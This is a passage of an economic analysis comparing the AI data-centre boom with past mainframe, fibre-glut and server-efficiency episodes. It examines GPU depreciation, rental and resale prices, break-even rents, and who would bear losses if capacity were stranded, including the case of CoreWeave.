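Computing began to move back into data centres within a few years. In 1994 fewer than 1% of Gartner's large corporate clients kept servers in their data centres, according to Peak and Azadmanesh. A year later nearly all of them did, and by 1996 an estimated 60% had ten or more there. They moved the servers because data-centre staff supported them better, protected them from theft and controlled costs.

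The two researchers concluded from this and the sales figures that computing swings between central and local machines, and they predicted a partly centralised period from 1997. The web and then cloud computing confirmed their prediction. However, two swings are too few to establish a regular cycle, and the researchers were only half right in expecting mainframes to play a large part in the new period.

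*The Mainframe Paradox* reports that the total installed capacity of mainframes has grown more than tenfold since 2000, and attributes the growth to PCs and smartphones. Someone who checks a bank balance on a phone several times a day, for instance, may be sending work to a mainframe each time. This is encouraging for data-centre owners because personal devices created work for central computers. But tenfold growth over 25 years is only about 10% a year.

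Most of the work that returned to central computers ran on different hardware from the old mainframes. *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007) describes how microprocessors became the basis of every kind of computer, the largest being clusters of up to a million processors. The revival of central computing therefore did little for anyone left with an old mainframe. Similarly, if devices took over much of AI in 2028 and data centres won the work back in 2034, the data centres would run it on chips bought in 2034.

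### How far the PC resembles on-device AI

Time-sharing and batching both keep an expensive machine busy, but users stop caring about this once the machine is cheap enough. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T who studied internet traffic, observed that people bought 800 MHz PCs and left them idle over 99% of the time because they wanted a quick response. Similarly, a laptop owner who generates text for two minutes a day does not mind that the model sits idle the rest of the time.

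Batching also lets a single read of a model from memory serve many requests, a saving that time-sharing lacked. Cheaper chips won't remove that saving, and they make data centres cheaper too. Mainframes lost their advantage because a different, much cheaper kind of chip appeared, but if that happened again, data centres could buy the new chips as readily as phone makers could.

On-device AI also depends on data centres in a way that PCs never depended on mainframes. Somebody who bought a spreadsheet program in 1985 could use it for ten years without a central computer, whereas the model on a phone is trained in a data centre, and so is any newer model that replaces it.

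### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

The fibre glut began with a mistaken belief, common in the telecoms industry in the late 1990s, that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced a version of the claim to an American Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which said traffic doubled every 100 days. The department's source was UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. UUNET's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network, which was gaining market share, but reporters and investors applied the figure to the whole internet.

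Odlyzko showed that the claim couldn't be true. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, so over six years it would grow by:

16⁶ ≈ 17 million times

The main American networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, it would have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most of those users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

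Internet traffic doubled every few months in 1995 and 1996, which may be why people believed it kept growing that fast afterwards. Apart from that spurt, it roughly doubled each year. No other communications service grew as fast, but companies were planning for much more. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited the faster rate to financial analysts as proof that American fibre couldn't keep up with demand.

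AI companies have better evidence of growth than Crowe had, since Google publishes figures for its own token traffic. But investors could still mistake growth in tokens for growth in computing, much as investors in 1998 mistook one company's capacity for everybody's traffic.

### More data through each fibre

While companies were laying cable, engineers were finding ways to send more data through it. An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light. With wavelength-division multiplexing, several lasers of different colours share one fibre, and each colour carries a separate stream. The number of fibres a company needs is:

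F = T / (w × r)

Suppose a telecoms company's traffic doubles every year for three years, rising eightfold. Over the same period, new equipment raises the number of wavelengths on each fibre from 1 to 16 and the data each wavelength carries from 2.5 to 10 gigabits a second. Each fibre can then carry 64 times as much data, so the company needs only an eighth as many fibres as when it started.

The improvement also applied to fibre already in the ground, because the company only had to change the equipment at the ends. More efficient AI software likewise lets installed chips produce more answers, so some of the chips on order may prove unnecessary.

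Capacity grew faster than traffic on the link between SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, and the United States, which Odlyzko tracked from May 1996 to February 2001. Traffic grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%. Over the period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four-fifths.

Those users did not respond much to extra capacity. When SWITCH tripled the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth. Two large capacity increases in 2000 had no greater effect. This counts against the expectation that cheaper AI will automatically fill data centres through the Jevons paradox. But the evidence comes from one academic link whose users may not have paid for what they sent, so it is a weak guide to how paying customers respond to a lower price.

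Many households couldn't have used the cheap capacity anyway, because their connections were too slow. Odlyzko expected these "last mile" connections to matter more than long-distance fibre once the glut had set in. The time companies need to reorganise their work around AI may be a similar bottleneck, and cheaper tokens won't remove it.

### How much fibre stayed dark

Engineers call a fibre dark until its owner attaches the equipment that sends light through it. The American Prospect, citing The New York Times, reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre and had lit only 5% of it. Wired gives an estimate of 11% lit for cables between major American and European cities.

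Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an analyst's statement that even on working fibres, carriers were using only 10% of the available wavelengths. If they had lit 5% of the fibres and used 10% of the wavelengths on each, they were using 0.5% of what the cables could carry. With traffic doubling every year, using the rest would take 7.6 years, and longer if the equipment kept improving.

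These percentages overstate the waste. Fibre is a small part of the cost of a cable route, so a company that has paid to dig a trench may as well put in many more strands than it needs. By the Times's figures, each mile of fibre cost only $350. Companies have no such reason to buy spare AI chips, because computing hardware is most of the cost of an AI data centre. The nearest equivalents to spare fibre in a data centre are land and spare grid connections.

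Some people in the industry denied there was a glut. A study by the consultancy TeleChoice, reported in eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast*, looked at 22 routes between the 12 largest American cities. It found that 63% were at or near capacity and only four had a surplus, and forecast that customers would use up most of the available bandwidth within three years. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* explains that TeleChoice objected to counting dark fibre. TeleChoice's biggest telecoms client was Williams Communications, which owned a national network and filed for bankruptcy in April 2002.

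TeleChoice may have been right about lit fibre, but a carrier could quickly light more. Microsoft and Amazon are likewise reporting a shortage only of the capacity they can use today. Building a data centre takes much longer than lighting a fibre, so an AI shortage can last longer than a bandwidth shortage could, and new capacity can keep arriving for longer after the shortage ends.

### Bankruptcies

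*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) counts 19 national fibre networks in the United States by 2001, up from four in the early 1990s, and reports that almost all of the companies were in bankruptcy in 2002. According to Noam (2006), the telecoms industry worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, its shares lost $4 trillion in value and its capital spending halved.

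Prices fell most on routes where several companies had built networks. Wired reported that capacity between Paris and Frankfurt, a route many networks served, cost about a tenth as much as capacity between Frankfurt and Belgrade. Carriers that came out of bankruptcy without their old debts could charge even less.

An accurate traffic forecast did not protect Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables. The company based its original plan on traffic doubling every year, which was correct, but it also assumed that rivals would struggle to get suitable fibre, ships and permits. Rivals obtained them, encouraged by the myth that traffic was growing much faster, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. Its costly expansion on land contributed. A cautious data-centre owner could suffer in the same way if less cautious rivals drove down the price of computing.

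Hogendorn disputes the usual story that companies built too many networks. Many of them had swapped or leased space in one another's cables, so the same route appeared on several companies' maps. Swaps and leases made up more than half of the new entry, and Hogendorn concludes that only these were excessive. The carriers amounted to about eight equal competitors when measured by the miles they owned. But this analysis counts a mile of route the same whether the cable holds 12 strands or 400, so it can't rule out that companies put too much fibre into each route.

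AI announcements can lead to similar double counting. A single data centre can appear in the plans of the company that builds it, the cloud provider that leases it and the AI developer that rents its chips. Adding up all three plans would make the boom look much larger than it is.

Hogendorn also distinguishes between assets that a bankrupt company can move and those it can't. Railway track has no other use, so when American railways failed in the 19th century, they shed their debts and kept competing. Fibre routes are similar, but the equipment at their ends can be moved to another route or owner. In a data centre, the building and its power supply resemble the track, and the chips resemble the fibre equipment. Selling chips can help an owner whose customers have left, but not when every other owner is trying to sell too.

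### What became of the fibre

The surplus lasted for more than a decade after the crash. TeleGeography's *Long haul capacity market trends* reports that operators had lit only 17% of the potential capacity of cables across the Atlantic in 2013, and 30% by 2017. These percentages include newer cables, and better equipment kept raising the capacity of the old ones, so the amount of data grew far more than the percentages suggest.

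Much of the fibre laid around 2000 seems never to have carried traffic, because better fibre came on the market first. The ducts stayed useful for longer. Carriers had often buried four and filled only one, and some later pushed new fibre through the empty ones.

Unused fibre can last for decades, but a lot of it still became obsolete in the ground. Newer AI chips overtake old ones within a few years, so a surplus that took ten years to absorb would leave owners with chips worth very little. The buildings, cooling and grid connections could stay useful for longer, as the ducts did, but they account for less than a third of the cost.

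### When efficiency cancelled growth

For a long period, data centres hardly grew even though demand for them was rising. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a study in *Science* by Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues, and gives the following changes in the world's data centres between 2010 and 2018.

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
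| Stored data capacity | 26 times as much |
| Data traffic | 11 times as much |
| Computing output | 6.5 times as much |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Electricity | 6% more, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours |

The study measures output in compute instances, which are virtual machines, or programs that each behave like a separate computer. Several can run on one physical server. Companies had often given each application its own server, which then spent most of its time waiting. By putting many virtual machines on each server, operators cut the number of servers per task to a fifth. That explains the modest rise in servers:

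6.5 ÷ 5 = 1.3

Servers also became more efficient, and operators spent less electricity on cooling. Output grew by about 26% a year and electricity per unit of output fell by about 20% a year, so total electricity use grew by only about 1% a year (1.26 × 0.80 ≈ 1.01).

Anyone who assumed in 2010 that 6.5 times the computing would need 6.5 times the servers would have bought five times as many as they needed. The industry as a whole avoided that mistake by adding servers as it needed them, and the efficiency gain came largely from using machines that had been idle. In the fibre glut, by contrast, the gain came after companies had committed their money.

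The record is open to dispute. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares an estimate from Masanet's group of 196 terawatt-hours in 2020 with one of 400 from another researcher, Ralph Hintemann, and treats both groups' models as credible. Compute instances are also an imprecise measure of computing work, because one virtual machine can do much more than another.

### Why the flat years ended

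In 2020 Koomey and the other researchers thought existing technology could hold electricity use steady through one more doubling of output, if governments and companies kept pushing for efficiency. At 26% a year, output doubles in three years, so by their estimate the flat period might have ended around 2021. Savings from virtual machines also run out once servers are full.

American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with about 70 a decade earlier, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, expect consumption to reach 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. That would be growth of about 22% a year, most of it from AI.

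Their forecast is weak evidence that customers will want all this computing. They started from the number of chips that manufacturers are expected to ship, assumed how heavily those chips will be used, and left out technological breakthroughs and market changes. In 2016, forecasters expected American data centres to use little more electricity in 2020 than in 2014, and had no way to foresee the AI boom. Forecasters working during the boom could just as easily fail to foresee its end.

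There is also room for another large gain in efficiency. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers will use only 20% of their maximum computing capacity for inference in 2030, compared with 80% for training. Busy chips often run well below their top speed, so this doesn't mean that four-fifths of the inference chips will be idle. But if operators raised the inference figure from 20% to 40%, they could do twice as much inference on the same machines. They could then meet demand growing at 50% a year for about 20 months without buying more inference chips.

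Efficiency helped big data centres in the 2010s, as companies closed small, wasteful server rooms and moved the work to the cloud. It may help them again. Batching lets data centres run a given model more efficiently than users' devices can, so a drive to save electricity would tend to keep AI work in data centres. The danger for owners is that they would need fewer chips for the same work, and AI companies are ordering chips much further ahead than server buyers did in 2010.

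### Conditions for stranded capacity

| Condition | Mainframes and time-sharing | Fibre, about 1998–2002 | Data centres, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers could do the work elsewhere | Yes, on minicomputers and PCs | Only on rival networks | Yes, but work moved into the cloud |
| New technology let existing equipment do much more | No, it made new small machines cheaper | Yes, through extra wavelengths | Yes, through virtual machines |
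| Companies built far ahead of demand | Little sign of it | Yes, on a false growth rate | No, servers grew by only 30% |
| Many rivals built the same capacity | No, IBM dominated | Yes, 19 national networks | Yes, but mostly as customers arrived |
| Outcome | Time-sharing disappeared and mainframe makers lost sales | Most fibre stayed dark and most carriers failed | Servers became busier, with no general glut |

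## How long AI hardware keeps its value and who bears the losses

Most of an AI data centre's cost goes on chips and servers that become outdated within a few years. The building, the grid connection and much of the cooling equipment can last for decades. If companies have built too much, they could lose most of what they paid for chips but still own sites that somebody can use later. Lenders, AI companies and electricity customers would share the loss with the owners.

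### What can be reused

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that installing an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, electrical systems and liquid cooling. The rack itself accounts for two-thirds of that, close to the share Epoch AI finds for whole data centres. This comes to about $62,500 per GPU, of which roughly $42,000 is for equipment with a short life.

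The parts of a data centre other than the chips can serve several generations of chips. A grid connection may be the easiest part to sell. Burch (2025), in *Economics of the AI Build-Out*, describes investors who buy land, add a basic power supply and resell it for several times the price. But in a general glut of computing capacity, fewer buyers would want such sites.

Old buildings can't always support new chips. Burch cites an Nvidia forecast that server racks in 2027 will need 30 times as much energy as standard racks did in 2025, so a new generation of chips may need new wiring and cooling. An owner could fill the building with ordinary cloud servers instead, but those draw about a tenth as much power per rack, so most of the expensive electrical equipment would go unused.

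Chips have fewer uses than buildings, but older chips can still be used for easier work. After newer chips take over training frontier models, older ones can run finished models, adapt small ones or do scientific computing. An accounting dispute concerns how long that work stays profitable.

### The dispute over depreciation

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 American housing collapse, accuses the big technology companies of assuming that their chips last too long. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Nvidia releases new products every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks the chips realistically last two to three years. He estimates that companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

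Suppose a company buys $120 billion of servers. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, it deducts $20 billion a year from profit. If it uses three years, it deducts $40 billion a year. Choosing six years therefore raises reported profit by $20 billion a year for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount for the next three. The company spends the same cash either way, but investors who look only at early profits will think the business earns more than it does.

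theCUBE Research has compiled the server lives that three cloud companies use, and Hudson Labs gives Meta's.

| Company | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years | 6 years | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Meta | – | 4 to 5 years | 5.5 years |

Amazon and Meta both changed their estimates of how long their servers would last on 1 January 2025, but in opposite directions. Amazon's shorter estimate cut its net income for the year by $1.0 billion, while Meta's longer one added $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Amazon attributed its decision to the faster pace of technological change, in a filing quoted by the accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky. It had also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to her newsletter, Deep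 Quarry. The two companies may use their servers differently, but the contrast shows how much the accounting rules leave to companies' judgement.

Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips last and how much work they do, according to the National Law Review. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argues that better software keeps old hardware productive. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft reports higher profits when it spreads their cost over more years.

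The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal thinks the two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Rajgopal (2026) writes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip still working doesn't prove that the company spread its cost correctly or that the purchase was a good investment.

He also explains why write-downs tend to come late. Under American rules, a company compares an asset's book value with the total cash it expects from the asset, without reducing the value of cash that will arrive years later. If a chip has a book value of $20,000 and should bring in $5,500 a year for four more years, the total is $22,000 and the company writes nothing down. An investor who wants a 12% return would pay only about $16,700 for that income. If the forecast drops to $4,500 a year, the total falls below the book value, and the company must write the chip down to its market value all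 at once. Companies usually test whole groups of assets together, so the cash expected from profitable chips can offset the shortfall on unprofitable ones.

### What older chips rent for

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures depreciation by how fast an asset's rental value falls with age. The paper applies this measure to AI models, but it also suits chips, because a chip that still earns a good rent is worth something regardless of its book value.

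In December 2025, the owner of an H100 was probably covering its running costs several times over, though perhaps not the cost of buying it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reported that the chip's rent had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by then, and argued that owners were earning little more than their running costs. But *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the running costs of a newer, 72-GPU rack at about $0.2 million a year, or 32 cents per GPU-hour, which is less than a sixth of the H100's rent.

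Rents have since recovered. On 7 September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, an H200 for $4.56 and a B200 for $6.75, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Princeton CITP had warned that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, was about 25 times as efficient and would make the H100 uneconomic. But customers were paying about half as much for an H100 as for a B200, which suggests that they were not getting 25 times as much from the B200.

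The even older A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is also in demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity on offer in September, up from 74% in March. On one open-weight model with few active parameters, the A100 produced tokens at less than half the H100's cost because it was much cheaper to rent. However, the tests used different software on the two chips, and Ornn sells price data to this market.

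These rents are evidence against Burry's estimate of two to three years, but they come from a period of shortage. Duprey says Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Ornn's own estimates put the hourly price of a five-year B200 contract at 54% of the one-month price, which implies that rents in the fourth and fifth years will fall to about 31% of today's.

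Advertised rents can also overstate what owners earn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that advertised H100 prices in mid-October had a median of $3.53 an hour, almost 30% above the index of what customers paid.

### What older chips sell for

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, tracked prices on eBay. An Nvidia V100 that cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 sold for $60 by March 2026, and an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2020 sold for $1,900. They fitted this curve to each chip's prices:

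P(t) = P₀·e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since launch, and τ sets how quickly the chip loses value. If β is greater than 1, the monthly percentage loss grows as the chip ages. The estimates are β = 2.43 and τ = 48.3 months for the V100, and β = 4.66 and τ = 61.7 months for the A100. The table compares the resulting resale values with the book value of a chip bought at launch and depreciated evenly over six years.

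| Years since launch | V100 resale value | A100 resale value | Book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 92% | 50% |
| 4 | 37% | 73% | 33% |
| 5 | 18% | 42% | 17% |
| 6 | 7% | 13% | 0% |

For chips bought at launch, a six-year life looks about right or even cautious. But the curves are based on few prices, almost none of them from the first three years. They also measure age from launch, while most companies keep buying a chip long after that. Someone who paid full price for an A100 two years after launch owned a chip worth 13% of its cost four years later, when its book value was still 33%. Burry's criticism is strongest for purchases like these.

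The H100 shows the same pattern. Epoch AI assumes it cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and Cao and colleagues list a used one at $18,500 in March 2026. At that price, an H100 bought in 2023 had kept 62% of its value after almost three years. One bought in 2025 had kept 71% after perhaps one year, compared with 83% under straight-line depreciation over six years.

A second-hand V100 chip that costs $60 can still do useful work. Cao and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 128 of them, and the whole cluster would now cost about $22,000. Running such a cluster makes financial sense only where electricity is cheap, because the old chips use far more energy per token than newer ones. Chips like these reach the end of their economic life when their revenue no longer covers their electricity costs, often long before they break.

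### The price a chip must earn

An owner needs to recover the cost of a chip and earn a return on the money while it is tied up. If K is the installed cost, r the yearly return and n the chip's life in years, the sum needed each year is:

A = K·r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

A year has 8,760 hours, and the owner sells a fraction u of them. The price needed per hour is then:

p = A ÷ (8,760·u)

If the installed cost is $50,000 and the return is 12%, the minimum Gartner assumes, A is about $13,870 a year over five years. At 80% utilisation, the owner sells 7,008 hours a year and must charge about $2.00 an hour to cover A. The table gives the hourly price for other hardware lifetimes and utilisation rates, assuming the hardware has no resale value at the end.

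| Life of the chip | 80% utilisation | 60% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.97 | $3.96 | $5.94 |
| 5 years | $1.98 | $2.64 | $3.96 |
| 6 years | $1.74 | $2.31 | $3.47 |

Halving utilisation doubles the price, and cutting the hardware's life from five years to three raises the price by half. Power and other running costs come to 32 cents for every hour of the year. At 80% utilisation, they add 40 cents to each hour sold, which brings the price to about $2.40 an hour if the hardware lasts five years.

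According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, well below $2.40. By September 2026 the short-term rent was well above $2.40. The chip was a year older and no faster, but demand for it had grown. A chip's useful life therefore depends as much on the market as on the hardware.

The calculation slightly overstates the price because it assigns the whole cost of the building to one set of chips. If $16,000 of the $50,000 pays for buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the price before running costs drops from $1.98 to about $1.65, but the owner benefits only if somebody wants to fill the building with new chips later.

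*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* gives a much more optimistic estimate, that a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. This estimate relies on cloud companies' quoted rents, which work out at $10 to $16 per GPU-hour. At September's B200 rent and 80% utilisation, the same rack would take about 17 months. At Ornn's price for a five-year contract, it would take a little over two years even if the customer paid for every hour. These payback times are still short, which explains why companies keep buying racks.

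### How a small loss of demand hurts

If the owner of the $50,000 chip sells 80% of its hours at $2.50 each, the chip brings in about $17,500 a year. Running costs of $2,800 leave about $14,700, a return of over 14%. Suppose devices then take 14% of the work, the earlier rough estimate for easy requests, and competition for the remaining customers lowers the price by a fifth.

| | Before | After |
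|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 69% |
| Price per hour | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Revenue per year | $17,500 | $12,100 |
| Left after running costs | $14,700 | $9,300 |
| Total over five years | $73,600 | $46,300 |

The owner no longer recovers even the original $50,000, let alone earns a return on it. The owner loses more from the lower price than from the lost customers, because the lower price applies to every hour still sold. The owner also has to charge less per hour when making up for the idle time would require charging more.

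As in the earlier data centre example, the owner would lose more by switching the chip off, because it still brings in $9,300 a year more than it costs to run. Rents would have to fall from $2.00 to around 30 or 40 cents an hour before an owner gained by shutting down a modern chip. Owners would shut down old chips first, because they use more electricity for the same work. An early sign of a glut, besides falling rents, would therefore be a lot of V100s and A100s for sale while the newest data centres stayed busy.

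### Who bears the losses

**Hyperscalers** have enough income from other businesses to survive a glut, though it would cut their profits for several years.

Some of the hyperscalers' exposure doesn't appear on their balance sheets. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler rents computing from a neocloud and resells it to an AI company. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its customer has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler earns a share of the revenue without adding to its balance sheet. If the AI company stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes the neocloud. Alphabet's guarantees and leases that haven't begun, which total $229 billion, carry a similar risk.

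AI companies often rent chips on four- or five-year contracts. If a company rents 50,000 chips at $3 an hour each and the market price then falls to $2, it pays $438 million a year more than a rival that waited and rented the same computing power at the lower price.

Lenders to neoclouds often take the chips as security, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose a bank lends $30,000 at 10% against equipment worth $40,000, and the borrower repays in equal instalments over five years. After three years the borrower still owes about $13,700. If it fails then and the equipment sells for half its original price, the bank recovers the full balance. If many borrowers fail together and the equipment sells for only a quarter of its original price, the bank loses about $3,700. In April the International Monetary Fund warned about the combination of debt and fast obsolescence, according to Shaping Tomorrow's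 *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026).

**Electricity customers** may pay for the power lines and substations that data centres need. Burch reports that utilities spread the cost of this equipment over all their customers, and cites a study that found large users' bills didn't cover the cost of the equipment serving them. Another study forecast that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would raise American electricity rates by an average of 8% by 2030. If a data centre closes early, the utility still has to pay for the equipment but has one fewer large customer to share the cost.

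### CoreWeave

Lenders can quickly change their minds about a neocloud such as CoreWeave. In June 2026, CoreWeave's landlord Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, for a data centre that CoreWeave would use (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

By mid-October, investors were demanding a yield of more than 16% on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, a level that usually signals distress. Its shares fell by over 15% in a day. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) puts CoreWeave's debt at about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) gives $35.6 billion at the end of June. The company may have borrowed heavily over the summer, or the two figures may measure different things. Analysts expected it to lose $2.13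 billion for the year on revenue of nearly $13 billion.

A higher yield raises the interest CoreWeave must pay on new borrowing, but not on bonds it has already sold. The company plans to spend $35–39 billion this year, about three times its revenue, and must borrow much of that. At an interest rate of 16% instead of 12%, the break-even price of the $50,000 chip rises from $1.98 to $2.18. A drop in utilisation to 60% would raise it more, but being unable to borrow at all would prevent the company from finishing its data centres.

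The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to about 10% of the insured sum a year, which BNN Bloomberg says implies a 63% chance of default within five years. That probability depends on how much lenders would lose. A simple estimate is:

1 − e^(−0.10 × 5 ÷ L)

L is the share of their money that lenders lose in a default. The implied probability of default is 63% if L is a half and 49% if it is three-quarters. The true probability is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for taking the risk.

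CoreWeave's shares later rebounded, rising 18% after its latest results, but *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the bond market sent the opposite signal. The two reactions can both be reasonable, because shareholders have no cap on their gains if CoreWeave's expansion succeeds, whereas lenders earn only interest and have more to fear from further borrowing.

Gartner forecasts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. That figure includes takeovers as well as bankruptcies, and lenders might recover all their money in a takeover. Gartner blames cost pressure and overly similar business models, Dina reports.

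### Ways to limit the risk

A company that staggers its purchases, replacing a fifth of its chips every year, can shrink by a fifth within a year of a fall in demand by not replacing the oldest ones. This works poorly in a boom. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimates for the world as a whole, about 70% of it is less than a year old, and hardly any is due for replacement.

Burch puts the average data-centre lease at seven years, so a tenant whose chips last five must either buy a second set or pay two years' rent on space it doesn't need. A shorter lease leaves that risk with the landlord, who will usually charge for it. Short chip-rental contracts likewise leave the risk with the chips' owner. SemiAnalysis points out that neoclouds with short contracts gained most when chip rents rose, because they could raise their prices sooner, but in a glut they would also be the first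 to cut prices.

Companies can resell capacity they don't need. During the shortage in early 2026, some customers divided up their rented clusters and sublet them. But subletting, like selling chips, helps little when many companies try it at once, as they would after a shift to on-device AI.

### Why short lives cut both ways

A surplus of AI chips can't last long because the chips have short working lives. If data centres lost half of their work and demand then grew by 20% a year, they would take 3.8 years to recover it. If owners also retired a fifth of their capacity each year without replacing it, the gap would close in about 1.7 years, or longer if most of the chips were new when demand fell. Each round of replacement also lets a company reconsider how much capacity it needs, with better evidence about what phones and laptops can do. Owners of optical fibre could not do this once they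 had buried it.

But the owner of a chip can't wait long. If the $50,000 chip earns nothing for its first two years, the owner must recover the cost and the missed return in the remaining three, which raises the break-even price from $1.98 to $3.73 an hour. A building with a 20-year life that was empty for its first two years would need only about 29% more income in each later year. The chip's owner would also have to charge the higher price when the chip is older and competing with newer chips that do the same work for less.
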